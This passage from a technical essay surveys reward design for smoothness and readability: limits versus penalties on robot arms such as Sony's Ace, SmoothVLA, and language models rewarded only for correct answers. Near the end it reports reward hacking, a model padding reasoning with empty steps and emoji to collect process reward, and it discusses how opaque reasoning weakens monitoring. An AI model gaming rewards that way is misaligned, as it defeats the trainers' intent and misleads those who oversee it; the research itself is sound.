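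The instructions worked, though not on every shot. In the matches against elite players, Ace's returns mostly had topspin when $w_s$ was at least 0.75 and mostly had backspin when it was −0.75 or less. They also landed significantly closer to the target when $w_p$ was at least 0.75 than when it was 0.25 or less. Across the April matches, Ace's strongest topspin return spun at 596 radians per second (95 revolutions per second), and its strongest backspin return spun at 486 radians per second (77 revolutions per second).

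### Smoothness as an optimisation problem

Every 32 milliseconds, the policy outputs a waypoint, which is a target state for each joint to reach at the end of the next 32 milliseconds. An optimiser then calculates how each joint should get there, so the policy does not control the motors directly.

The optimiser splits the interval into four pieces of $\tau = 8$ milliseconds and picks a constant jerk for each. Let $j_l$ be the jerk in piece $l$, and let $x_l$ be the joint's position, velocity and acceleration at the start of that piece. For each joint, the problem is

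$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\,(j_0^2 + j_1^2 + j_2^2 + j_3^2) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{l+1} = A\,x_l + b\,j_l, \\
& j_{\min} \le j_l \le j_{\max}, \\
& x_{\min} \le x_l \le x_{\max}, \\
& x_{\text{target}} - \Delta x \le x_4 \le x_{\text{target}} + \Delta x, \\
& x_4 \in X_\infty.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint describes motion at constant jerk. If the joint starts a piece of duration $\tau$ with velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$, and its jerk is $j$, its position changes by $v\tau + a\tau^2/2 + j\tau^3/6$, its velocity by $a\tau + j\tau^2/2$ and its acceleration by $j\tau$. The next two constraints are hard limits on jerk, position, speed and acceleration. Another requires the joint to end within a tolerance $\Delta x$ of the target. The last constraint ensures that the joint can continue safely afterwards. Solving the problem takes about 0.013 milliseconds.

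Suppose jerks of 4, −4, 8 and 0, in arbitrary units, would bring a joint to its target. Jerks of 2, 2, 2 and 2 lead to the same position, velocity and acceleration, but the optimiser picks them because their squares add up to 16 instead of 96.

However, the optimiser has little freedom. It chooses four jerks, and the target specifies three quantities, so apart from the tolerance, it can only add or subtract multiples of the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1. That is enough to remove a rapid wobble within the 32 milliseconds, but not to smooth the sequence of targets. If the policy chooses a target on the left and then one on the right, the arm will move between them as abruptly as the limits allow. Over a whole stroke, the limits are the main thing preventing violent movement.

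Duerr and colleagues tested the 32-millisecond interval by replaying 139 serves and 484 strokes recorded in the matches, simulating how differently trained policies would respond, and counting the returns. Choosing a target every 32 milliseconds worked better than every 16, 64 or 128. They think more frequent decisions did worse because the policy then has to learn a longer series of choices and needs better exploration.

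*Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2020) found a similar optimum on a simulated arm that had to keep a ball in place on a plate. The arm succeeded in 99.4% of attempts with 20 decisions a second, in 0.5% with 240, and never with 2.5.

### Looking beyond the next step

A movement can stay within every limit now and still make a violation unavoidable later. For example, a joint sliding along a rail at 3 metres per second, 10 cm from the end, may be within its position and speed limits. But if its maximum deceleration is 30 metres per second squared, it needs at least 15 cm to stop. With a limit on jerk it needs even more, because the braking cannot reach full strength at once.

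The set $X_\infty$ in the optimisation problem excludes such states because it contains only states from which the joint can stay within its limits forever. If every 32-millisecond movement ends in this set, there is always a next movement that keeps the joint within its limits.

Kiemel and Kröger achieve the same thing by a different route. At each decision, their method calculates the range of accelerations from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$ that leaves the joint a safe continuation. The network outputs a number $m$ between −1 and 1, which becomes the acceleration

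$$a = a_{\min} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min}).$$

Whatever the network outputs, the resulting movement is legal.

An arm can hit the table even with every joint well within its limits. Ace's software therefore also plans how the arm would come to rest after each movement, and checks both the movement and the stop for collisions. The simulated arm of 2020 had to learn from penalties to avoid collisions.

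### Limits compared with penalties

Duerr and colleagues did not test Ace with a jerk penalty in place of the optimiser, so their tests don't show how much the optimiser contributed to Ace's success. Kiemel and Kröger compared built-in limits with penalties on a simulated seven-jointed arm rewarded for moving as fast as possible. The gradual penalty began to reduce the reward once a joint passed half its maximum position or speed, while the sudden penalty cut it to zero when a joint exceeded a limit. The table gives average speed as a fraction of the maximum and, in brackets, the share of movements that broke a limit.

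| Method | 240 decisions a second | 20 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in limits | 0.91 (0%) | 0.88 (0%) |
| Gradual penalty | 0.51 (8.0%) | 0.44 (1.2%) |
| Sudden penalty | 0.71 (52.7%) | 0.58 (41.5%) |

The arm with built-in limits was the fastest and the only one that never broke them. The gradual penalty kept the arm away from its limits most of the time but reduced its speed by nearly half. Built-in limits suit this task because the reward is highest when the arm works right next to them. On a task that needs only gentle movement, the gap would probably be smaller.

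Better tuning of the penalty might have helped, but sometimes no penalty weight works. In a small example from *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), the task is to choose an angle $x$ between 0° and 90° that makes $\cos x$ as small as possible while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30°.

Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$, and no weight $c$ gives 30° as the answer. For $c$ below 1, the best angle is 90°, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. For $c$ above 1, it is 0°, which satisfies the limit but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary.

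Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it may take several training runs, because the weight sets how much task performance to trade for meeting the requirement. A limit on jerk, by contrast, is a physical quantity that an engineer can take from the robot's specifications. The 2020 arm's jerk penalty also had a threshold, but the arm could exceed it whenever the extra reward outweighed the penalty.

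Keeping smoothness out of the reward also avoids the risk that a struggling robot learns to stand still, because Ace loses no reward when it moves towards a ball and misses. The limits cap how rough its random early attempts can be, so the machine doesn't need a penalty to protect it.

The limits also make the simulation more reliable. Duerr and colleagues explain that the bounds in Ace's serve planner help keep the motors in a range where the model of each joint is accurate.

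### What a limit cannot express

A limit treats every movement below it as equally acceptable. If people prefer an arm that moves well below its maximum jerk, someone has to lower the limit, which also rules out the jerkier movements the arm might need for a difficult ball. A penalty still allows those movements. Ramirez and colleagues therefore recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and suggest penalties may be better for soft preferences.

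Ace's serve planner combines fixed limits with penalties. It must keep the arm within its limits, but the racket may miss its intended position, angle or speed slightly, with a steep penalty for larger errors. If the planner can't meet both requirements, it gives up accuracy rather than exceed a limit.

Other aspects of style have no obvious limit that would enforce them. Ace tends to hit the ball earlier after the bounce than people do, even when it would be better to step back from the table, and an early hit can satisfy every limit on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. Peter Duerr, the project's lead engineer, told Sony AI that this habit "just emerged" and that the team doesn't particularly like it. The habit may also narrow the variety of Ace's shots.

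Duerr expects better exploration to produce more humanlike timing. Discounting may also partly explain why Ace's timing differs from a human's. Ace was trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so a return that comes five decisions (160 milliseconds) sooner is worth about 5% more. That small advantage could determine which of two otherwise equal shots Ace plays.

For the 2026 matches, the team added a reward term for anticipation. It is larger when the arm is positioned to move the racket quickly in many directions, when more time passes between the bounce and the hit, and when the robot's base moves less during that time. The term therefore rewards getting into place early and waiting. It should also discourage very early hits, though Sony AI presents it as a way to handle faster opponents.

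Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace in April 2026, said the robot moves quickly into place, stops, and only then hits, which she found hard to read. The new term rewards this behaviour, although other changes to the robot may have contributed to it. The designers had to put a preference back into the reward to get the timing they wanted.

### Where the training balls came from

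Ace's initial-state distribution consists of incoming balls, each with a position, velocity and spin. In training for the April matches, 30% were serves and 70% rally shots. Balls generated in simulation made up 40% of the total. The rest came from models of human play: 36% from elite players, 18% from coaches and 6% from beginners.

The team fitted a probability model to each collection of recorded balls and drew new balls from it, rather than replaying the recordings. Roughly speaking, the model blurs each recorded ball, so a draw is similar to a recorded ball but not identical. A wider blur produces more balls unlike any on record, which makes the policy more robust. The team also mirrored the human shots from left to right.

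The recorded human shots cluster around what people usually play, so the policy practises most on the balls it is likely to face. The simulated balls cover that whole range and much more, including shots the recorded players rarely or never hit.

The starting balls are only useful if the policy can recognise them on the real table. In the tests with replayed shots, policies trained without spin measurements returned significantly fewer balls, but they still returned more than 65%, probably because they could infer some of the spin from the ball's recent path. Policies trained with perfect sensor readings also did worse on average than those trained with realistic noise. Leaving out random variation in the bounce on the table reduced performance only slightly.

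D'Ambrosio and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's 2024 robot, which has 17 separate policies, in rounds. They started with balls recorded from human play, trained policies in simulation, and had the robot play against people. They then added the balls from those games to the training data and trained again. As the robot improves, it keeps rallies going longer and faces harder shots, so the data forms a curriculum without anyone having to design its stages.

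Ace's training developed in a similar way after April 2025. The team added shots from those matches and from later sessions with professionals, who gave the robot less time to react. The team also used the new data to find errors in the simulator. When opponents began to hit harder smashes, the team found that the simulator overestimated air drag, so simulated balls came down sooner than real ones.

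## Pretrained robot models fine-tuned on success alone

Ace learned its strokes from scratch in simulation. Many robot arms start instead from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and outputs the robot's next movements. Developers train these models to copy human demonstrations, then often improve them by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success. The model picks up smoothness from the demonstrations, but the success reward doesn't penalize losing it.

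### From copying to trial and error

*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method. Developers take a vision-language model, the kind of network that scored walks for PhySA, and train it on a large, varied collection of robot recordings. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations of the tasks it will perform, which people record by operating the robot remotely. At each step, the model typically outputs six numbers for the change in the hand's position and orientation, and one for the gripper.

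Copying means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g),$$

where $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action, $o_t$ is what the robot observed and $g$ is the instruction. Every action in the demonstration counts towards this sum, so the model learns the style of the movement along with its purpose.

Copying is also limited by its demonstrations, which are expensive and rarely include the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on 200 human demonstrations, a real arm picked up a cube in only 10 of 30 trials. It often pushed the cube into a corner that none of the demonstrations had covered, and the gripper got stuck there.

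Reinforcement learning lets the model practise in such situations and can greatly raise its success rate. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from a model that had seen one demonstration per task and raised its success rate on a simulated benchmark from 48.9% to 99.2%. Pretraining also largely solves the problem of rare successes. Even on the longest tasks, the model succeeded 17% of the time before reinforcement learning. If every task had that rate, only about 22% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

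### Rougher movement after success-only training

*SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this second stage affects smoothness, using OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, on the same benchmark, LIBERO. LIBERO's four suites, each with ten tabletop tasks, test spatial arrangements, different objects, different goals and long sequences. The table gives the average jerk of the robot's hand in metres per second cubed.

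| Suite | After copying | After success-only training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.337 | 0.360 | 6.8% |
| Object | 0.374 | 0.390 | 4.3% |
| Goal | 0.383 | 0.407 | 6.3% |
| Long | 0.402 | 0.448 | 11.4% |
| Average | 0.374 | 0.402 | 7.5% |

Li and colleagues also plotted the path of the hand as it put a can of soup in a basket. The path was smooth after copying, but after success-only training it included detours and doubling back, and the hand jittered around the point where it grasped the can. None of this lowers the reward if the can ends up in the basket.

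The average increase in jerk is small. Jerk grows with the cube of speed, so an arm following the same path 2.4% faster would show the same 7.5% increase. But speed alone can't explain the detours, and jerk rose in all four suites. The averages have no error bars, so it is hard to say how much they would vary between training runs.

Li and colleagues attribute the roughness to random exploration combined with a sparse reward. Their training method, GRPO, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. This pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour in general, but doesn't target roughness specifically.

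### Rewarding smoothness only after success

SmoothVLA's reward for a whole attempt is

$$R = \text{success} \times (1 - \lambda \times \text{mean jerk}),$$

where success is 1 or 0 and $\lambda = 0.2$, a value the team chose by trying several. A success with a mean jerk of 0.402 earns 0.920, and one with a mean jerk of 0.374 earns 0.925. Every failure earns 0. A success therefore always beats a failure unless its mean jerk exceeds 5, more than ten times the averages in the table.

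The multiplication stops the model from earning reward by standing still. If the designers had instead subtracted the jerk penalty from every attempt, a failed attempt with a mean jerk of 0.4 would earn −0.08, while an arm that never moved would earn 0. GRPO would amplify this difference because it divides each attempt's deviation from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. In a group where every attempt failed, it would strongly reinforce the stillest one. With the multiplication, all the failures earn 0 and the group has no effect on training.

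The drawback is that a failed attempt gets no guidance, however close it came or smoothly the arm moved. This matters less for a model that already succeeds often, and OpenVLA succeeded in 82.1% of attempts on the Spatial suite after training only by copying demonstrations. Hermann and colleagues made the same choice for their block-stacking arm, deducting reward for rough contact only when the arm succeeded.

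Fu and colleagues warn that a jerk penalty tends to destabilise learning if it applies too early. Multiplying by success also helps avoid this in SmoothVLA, because the penalty starts to affect learning on each task only as successes appear.

Dividing by the standard deviation also determines how much smoothness counts. The last two columns show the scores GRPO would give four attempts with different amounts of jerk, first if all four succeeded and then if the roughest one failed.

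| Mean jerk | Reward for success | Score if all succeed | Score if the roughest fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.930 | +1.39 | +0.59 |
| 0.39 | 0.922 | +0.28 | +0.57 |
| 0.41 | 0.918 | −0.28 | +0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.910 | −1.39 | −1.73 |

When one of the four attempts fails, the other three get almost the same score, so the model mainly learns to succeed. When all four succeed, only smoothness affects the scores, so the model can learn from a group that would have provided no training signal under a plain success reward.

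In the all-success group, the size of the weight $\lambda$ makes no difference, because doubling it doubles both the gaps between rewards and the standard deviation that divides them. The designer therefore doesn't need a precise weight to get smoother movement once the model succeeds reliably. However, dividing by the standard deviation also makes tiny differences in jerk that nobody would notice count as much as large ones.

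### How much smoother, and at what cost

Li and colleagues report that SmoothVLA's movements were 13.8% smoother than those of the model trained on success alone, and 4.5% smoother than those of the model that only copied. The two figures are slightly inconsistent, because applying them to the averages above gives SmoothVLA a jerk of 0.347 and 0.357 respectively. Either value would mean that the arm moved slightly more smoothly than it did before reinforcement learning.

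SmoothVLA succeeded in 80.5% of attempts across the four suites. To isolate the effect of the smoothness term, the team trained models with three different rewards on the Spatial suite, ran each setup five times, and tested the models under both familiar and changed conditions.

| Test condition | Success only | Success plus random noise | Success and smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 84.5% | 83.2% | 85.6% |
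| Reworded instructions | 36.7% | 34.5% | 43.3% |
| Different lighting | 15.4% | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| Different background | 48.8% | 47.9% | 61.2% |
| Different layout | 55.7% | 51.8% | 64.4% |

The smoothness term didn't reduce success in any condition. It raised success by about one percentage point in familiar conditions and by 12 points with a different background. Random noise made results slightly worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from breaking ties between successes.

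The reason smoothness helps so much is less clear. Li and colleagues argue that smoother motion is more stable and easier to control, which could explain the gains when the layout changes, but it is harder to see why a smoother arm would perform better with reworded instructions. Perhaps the jerk term favours simpler movements that generalise better.

All of these results come from one base model in simulation, where jitter cannot wear out a motor or shake a camera. A stronger model might also have less room to improve its success rate. Fei and colleagues list another team's success-only method at 96.9% on the same four suites. At that rate, if all tasks were equally hard, 78% of groups of eight would contain only successes. A smoothness term would then have more influence on training but could raise the success rate only slightly.

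### A smoothness reward with no test for success

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) left success out of the reward in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*. Their method, EVA, trains a video generator instead of a vision-language-action model. Given a camera image and an instruction, the generator produces a short video of the robot doing the task. A second network, trained on robot recordings, infers the joint commands that would produce the motion in the video, and the robot carries them out.

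Generated videos can show arms that bend or jump in impossible ways, which leads to jerky commands. EVA therefore penalises commands for acceleration and jerk, and for exceeding the robot's speed and acceleration limits. No robot or simulator performs the movements during training, so there is no success signal to multiply by.

In early tests, the method raised success from 45.8% to 52.3% across 21 simulated tasks, and it also raised success on a real two-armed robot. In a smaller test on three tasks, the untrained generator succeeded in 46.7% of attempts. Training with the limits alone raised this to 56.7%, with the smoothness penalties alone to 63.3%, and with both to 68.3%. The limits alone helped less partly because commands can shake while staying within every limit.

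In another three-task test, smoothing the commands after the video was finished did not improve success, which was 53.0% without smoothing and 51.7% with it. EVA reached 65.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that smoothing can't repair a bad plan and may distort movements the task needs.

With longer training, the reward kept rising while some videos got worse. In some high-scoring videos the robot hardly moved, which incurs almost no smoothness penalty. In others the robot touched the object in the wrong way or had an unrealistic shape. A hand that closes smoothly beside a cup gets the same reward as one that closes smoothly around it.

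The researchers limited this problem by penalising the generator for drifting from its original behaviour and by stopping training early. To decide when to stop, they watched videos for a separate set of prompts and judged whether the robot still looked intact and was making progress on the task. SmoothVLA's multiplication automates part of this work, but it needs a simulator or a person to determine whether each attempt succeeded.

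### Scoring failures against past successes

Fei and colleagues addressed the other gap, the lack of guidance for failed attempts. Their method, SRPO, gives a failed attempt partial credit if it resembles the model's own successes. It has four steps:

1. Run a batch of attempts and record whether each one succeeds.
2. Convert the video of each attempt into a list of numbers, using a network pretrained on a large amount of video.
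3. Group similar successes together and find the centre of each group, since a task may have several good solutions.
4. Measure the distance $d$ from each failed attempt to the nearest centre.

A success earns 1. A failure earns

$$\frac{0.8}{1 + e^{(d - \bar d)/\sigma}},$$

where $\bar d$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances for all failures. A failure at the average distance earns 0.4, and one that is a standard deviation closer to a success earns 0.58.

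The model needed between 59 and 219 training steps per suite, and it learned faster than with plain GRPO, especially on long tasks. When it used 50 fixed expert demonstrations as the reference instead of its own successes, it needed nearly 1.4 times as many steps and reached a lower final success rate. Fei and colleagues think fixed examples become a poor guide when the model finds new ways to do the task.

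Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, give credit at every step instead of once per attempt. As with adversarial motion priors, the credit comes from a discriminator, which here learns to tell whether a combination of situation and action comes from a successful or a failed episode. If $f$ is its estimated probability of success, the reward at each step is

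$$r = r_{\text{success}} + \lambda \log\frac{f}{1-f},$$

with a cap on the size of the logarithm. The added term is positive for steps more typical of successes and negative for steps more typical of failures. For example, if the discriminator gives a probability of 0.8, the logarithm is 1.39. With $\lambda = 0.05$, as in most of their simulated tests, the step earns 0.07. The discriminator keeps learning from new episodes as the robot improves.

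They tested the method on π0, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters, using four simulated tasks on which it initially succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. With the method, π0 reached 90% success in about half as many steps as with the success reward alone. On a real arm with a smaller pretrained policy, the method reached more than 80% success on all three tasks, while the success reward alone produced no improvement on two of them.

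Tsao and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises this reward also maximises success, as long as the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Suppose the arm enters a situation from which it can no longer succeed. No earlier success went through that situation, so every remaining step gets the lowest possible score. A path to success can't score lower than that at any step, and it also earns the success reward.

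This guarantee differs from that of potential-based shaping, which preserves the ranking of all policies. Here, two policies that always succeed can earn different totals, so the added term can affect style. The term favours movements that are common in past successes and rare in past failures. Jitter that is equally common in both scores about zero, so the reward does not discourage it.

The term could also make the arm slow. Lingering in a promising position earns 0.07 per step, while each step of delay reduces a success reward of 1 by only about 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the arm lingers until time runs out, the episode counts as a failure and the discriminator learns to score lingering lower, but a slow success still counts as a success. Neither Fei's team nor Tsao's measured smoothness, so it is unknown whether their faster learning came with better or worse movement.

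### How far training moves the model

Success-only training does not always seem to make movement rough. Xiao and colleagues froze π0 and trained a small network for each task to correct its actions, rewarding only success. They describe the movements as smooth and quick, with almost no hesitation. They did not measure jerk, so this is weaker evidence than SmoothVLA's table, but both results could be right. Discounting may have removed dithering, as a penalty on duration did for the simulated three-jointed arm.

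Xiao and colleagues also capped the size of the corrections so that the arm would explore near π0's own behaviour. When the cap was too loose, early performance suffered, and when it was too tight, the arm explored too little and ended up less successful. Even with the cap, the trained movements were far from those of the original model.

In many of their tests, including those with π0, Tsao and colleagues used a stricter method that keeps the pretrained model fixed. Models like π0 generate a movement by gradually refining random noise, and a small added network learns to choose that noise. Each short movement is then one the pretrained model can already produce, which should preserve more of the demonstrators' style. This is worth testing by measuring jerk.

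Staying close to the demonstrations can also keep a model from finding a solution that works better. Fei and colleagues found that their model, which had seen one demonstration per task, learned new paths to the objects and new places to grasp them. It also moved the robot's hand into regions that a model trained on the full set of demonstrations never visited. They credit this variety for the model's better performance under changed conditions.

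Xiao and colleagues used their trained correction networks to record new demonstrations, then trained π0 to copy them. π0 began each attempt and the correction network took over after a random number of steps, so the recordings included recoveries from π0's mistakes. The correction networks' training episodes had also started from states π0 had reached. After π0 learned from 200 of these recordings, the real arm picked up the cube in all 30 trials, compared with 10 when π0 learned from human demonstrations. Copying also reproduces the style of the recordings, so a designer could discard jerky successes before training π0 on them.

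## Language models rewarded only for correct answers

Rewarding a language model only for correct answers leaves the same gap as rewarding a robot arm only for completing its task. When solving a mathematics problem, the model first writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, and then gives an answer. If only the answer counts, a clear argument and an unreadable one both earn a reward of 1 when they reach the right number. People may still want to read the reasoning to check the answer, or to notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't do.

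### Reasoning that mixed two languages

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage of copying human examples because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct answer and to putting the reasoning between a required pair of tags.

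The model was trained with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rarity of correct answers early in training was not much of an obstacle. If every training question had started at a 15.6% success rate, only about 7% of the groups of 16 attempts would have contained no correct answer.

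However, the reasoning became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a response. DeepSeek thinks this happened because the underlying model was trained mostly on text in those two languages. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model could have kept the reasoning closer to ordinary prose, but DeepSeek gave that penalty a weight of only 0.001. It also replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so drift could accumulate.

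### A reward for staying in one language

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a style term:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}.$$

DeepSeek added this share to the rest of the reward. Leaving the format reward aside, a correct answer to a mathematics problem with 70% of its words in the target language receives 1.7, and a wrong answer written entirely in that language receives 1. A correct answer therefore never receives less than a wrong one. However, the model's average reward can still rise when its accuracy falls. Going from 70% to 100% of words in the target language adds 0.3, which would offset a loss of up to 30 percentage points in accuracy. The jerk term in SmoothVLA multiplies the success reward, so failed attempts receive no reward for smoothness.

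DeepSeek measured the effect of the language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, while the share of words in the target language stayed stable when the reward was used. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered accuracy in coding. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

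Switching languages may help a model reason, whereas a robot arm's needless twitches do nothing for its task. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies reinforcement learning on correct answers as the main trigger for English-Chinese mixing. In its experiments, forcing a model to stay in one language significantly lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) summarises similar evidence from other languages that instructing a model to reason in the user's language makes the reasoning easier to audit but lowers accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. The tendency to switch also seems to grow with difficulty. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), reasoning models kept to the requested language less well on harder problems, while ordinary models stayed fairly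 stable.

The language reward is also a narrow measure of readability. A trace written entirely in English words can still be nonsense.

### Copying readable solutions

DeepSeek didn't rely on the language reward alone. It alternated between copying examples and reinforcement learning, in four stages:

1. The model copied thousands of readable solutions. DeepSeek had taken correct ones from R1-Zero, and people and another language model had rewritten them in a conversational style and in the language of the question.
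2. It trained by reinforcement learning with the language reward.
3. It copied about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were correct solutions to reasoning problems, after DeepSeek had thrown out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. It trained by reinforcement learning again, with the language reward and, near the end, learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

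The table gives percentage scores after each stage. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model | AIME | CNMO | GPQA | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
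| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

Training on the readable solutions lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training recovered those points, but R1 still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. Making the reasoning readable may explain some of that difference, but these results can't show how much, because the two models' training differed in many other ways and none of these benchmarks measures how readable the reasoning is.

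### Does better reasoning have to be less readable?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the gap into a formula. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the correct answer, the expected reward is

$$\sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

Training can change a model's reasoning in any way without affecting the reward, as long as the total probability of the correct answer stays the same. Sullivan and Koller measure how far the model drifts from human writing by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model assigns lower probability to what people would write. They prove that rewarding only answers puts no upper limit on this drift, while training the model to copy a fixed set of examples does limit it. The proof shows only that drift is possible.

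To see whether it does, they trained three small models on school mathematics, once by copying worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning on the answers. They then gave other small models the first part of each trace, without the question, and had them guess the answer it was leading to. Traces from the Llama and Gemma models were harder to follow after reinforcement learning, but there was almost no difference for the Qwen model.

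Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour. That is plausible, but three models and one dataset are limited evidence. They also found that Llama and Gemma models trained from different random seeds had more trouble following one another after reinforcement learning than after copying. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained from another seed will make a good monitor.

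In their most pessimistic result, Sullivan and Koller prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest achievable reward. They conclude that developers will have to accept less readable reasoning to keep improving their models, but this does not follow, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but answers more reliably. Its drift is 0.14 when it is right 99% of the time and 0.60 at 99.99%, and it grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, although the reasoning stays just as readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce drift, but they argue that on problems most people get wrong, a model that writes the usual wrong reasoning and then the right answer must be using words in a new sense. However, a model that gets these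 problems right could instead write a correct argument that people can follow.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models partial traces from 12 open models and checked whether the weaker models could finish the problems. Across 84,396 traces, the more accurate models tended to write less useful ones, with a correlation of −0.39, but there were exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and came 11th for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third for usefulness. Their traces were long and often repetitive.

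There is less evidence about the leading commercial models, because their developers often release only summaries of the reasoning. According to *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, excerpts from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain odd uses of words such as "marinade" and "illusions", and OpenAI reported more language mixing in GPT-5.3-Codex than in earlier models. Claude models appear to reason in more natural prose. A commenter in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* speculates that Anthropic trained them on readable reasoning from older Claude models.

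*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested two ways to improve a model's written reasoning, so that the model's answer really depends on it and another model can reach the same answer from it. Training the model to copy a small set of good examples before reinforcement learning substantially improved both properties. Adding the two properties to the reward also substantially improved them while maintaining accuracy.

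### Starting from a partial solution

Reverse curricula are easier to set up for text than for robots. The state is just the question and the text written so far, so a program can restart from the middle of a solution by pasting the first half after the question.

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, cut correct worked solutions at five or six points, at line breaks where possible. The model first completed solutions from the last cut, then from earlier ones, and finally from the question alone. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and in mathematics a wrong answer that was a number earned a small reward, which was 0.2 on the GSM8K set of school problems.

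Accuracy dropped sharply whenever training moved to a new stage. Xi and colleagues suspected that the model was overfitting to the easy early stages, so their final method, R³, mixed all the starting points throughout training. They tested the methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using eight tasks in mathematics, logic and reading.

| Training | GSM8K | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
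| Copying worked solutions | 41.6% | 60.2% |
| Reinforcement learning from the question | 44.7% | 61.5% |
| Reverse curriculum in stages | 47.7% | 62.8% |
| All starting points mixed (R³) | 50.5% | 65.6% |

Mixing the starting points helped more than ordering them did. The starting points furthest from the answer mattered most, and leaving out the easiest ones did little harm. Giving larger rewards for success from a distant starting point lowered the GSM8K score to between 42% and 45%.

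R³'s advantage on GSM8K also depended on the settings. Without the small reward for numerical answers, R³ scored 44.6%, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning with its standard settings. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model had a similar effect. Xi and colleagues measured only accuracy, not whether starting from human-readable solutions kept the model's own reasoning readable.

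### Paying for every step

A designer can also make the reward denser by scoring each step of the reasoning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using a process reward model, a second network that estimates whether the solution is correct so far. To label the training examples, they had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any completion reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing usually passes this test, because the model can still reach the right answer after it.

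The result resembled the circling bicycle. The model learned to pad its solutions with short, empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One padded solution collected a total reward of 146. Even steps scoring as low as 0.12 raised the total, since nothing was ever subtracted. In the main experiments a correct answer earned 5, so 42 such steps would have earned more than getting the problem right.

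Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold from every score and sets anything above zero to zero, so an extra step can never earn a positive reward. The other repair, called Delta, pays for the difference between successive scores. If $r_k$ is the score of step $k$ in a solution with $K$ steps, then

$$\text{reward for step } k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1, \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1, \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

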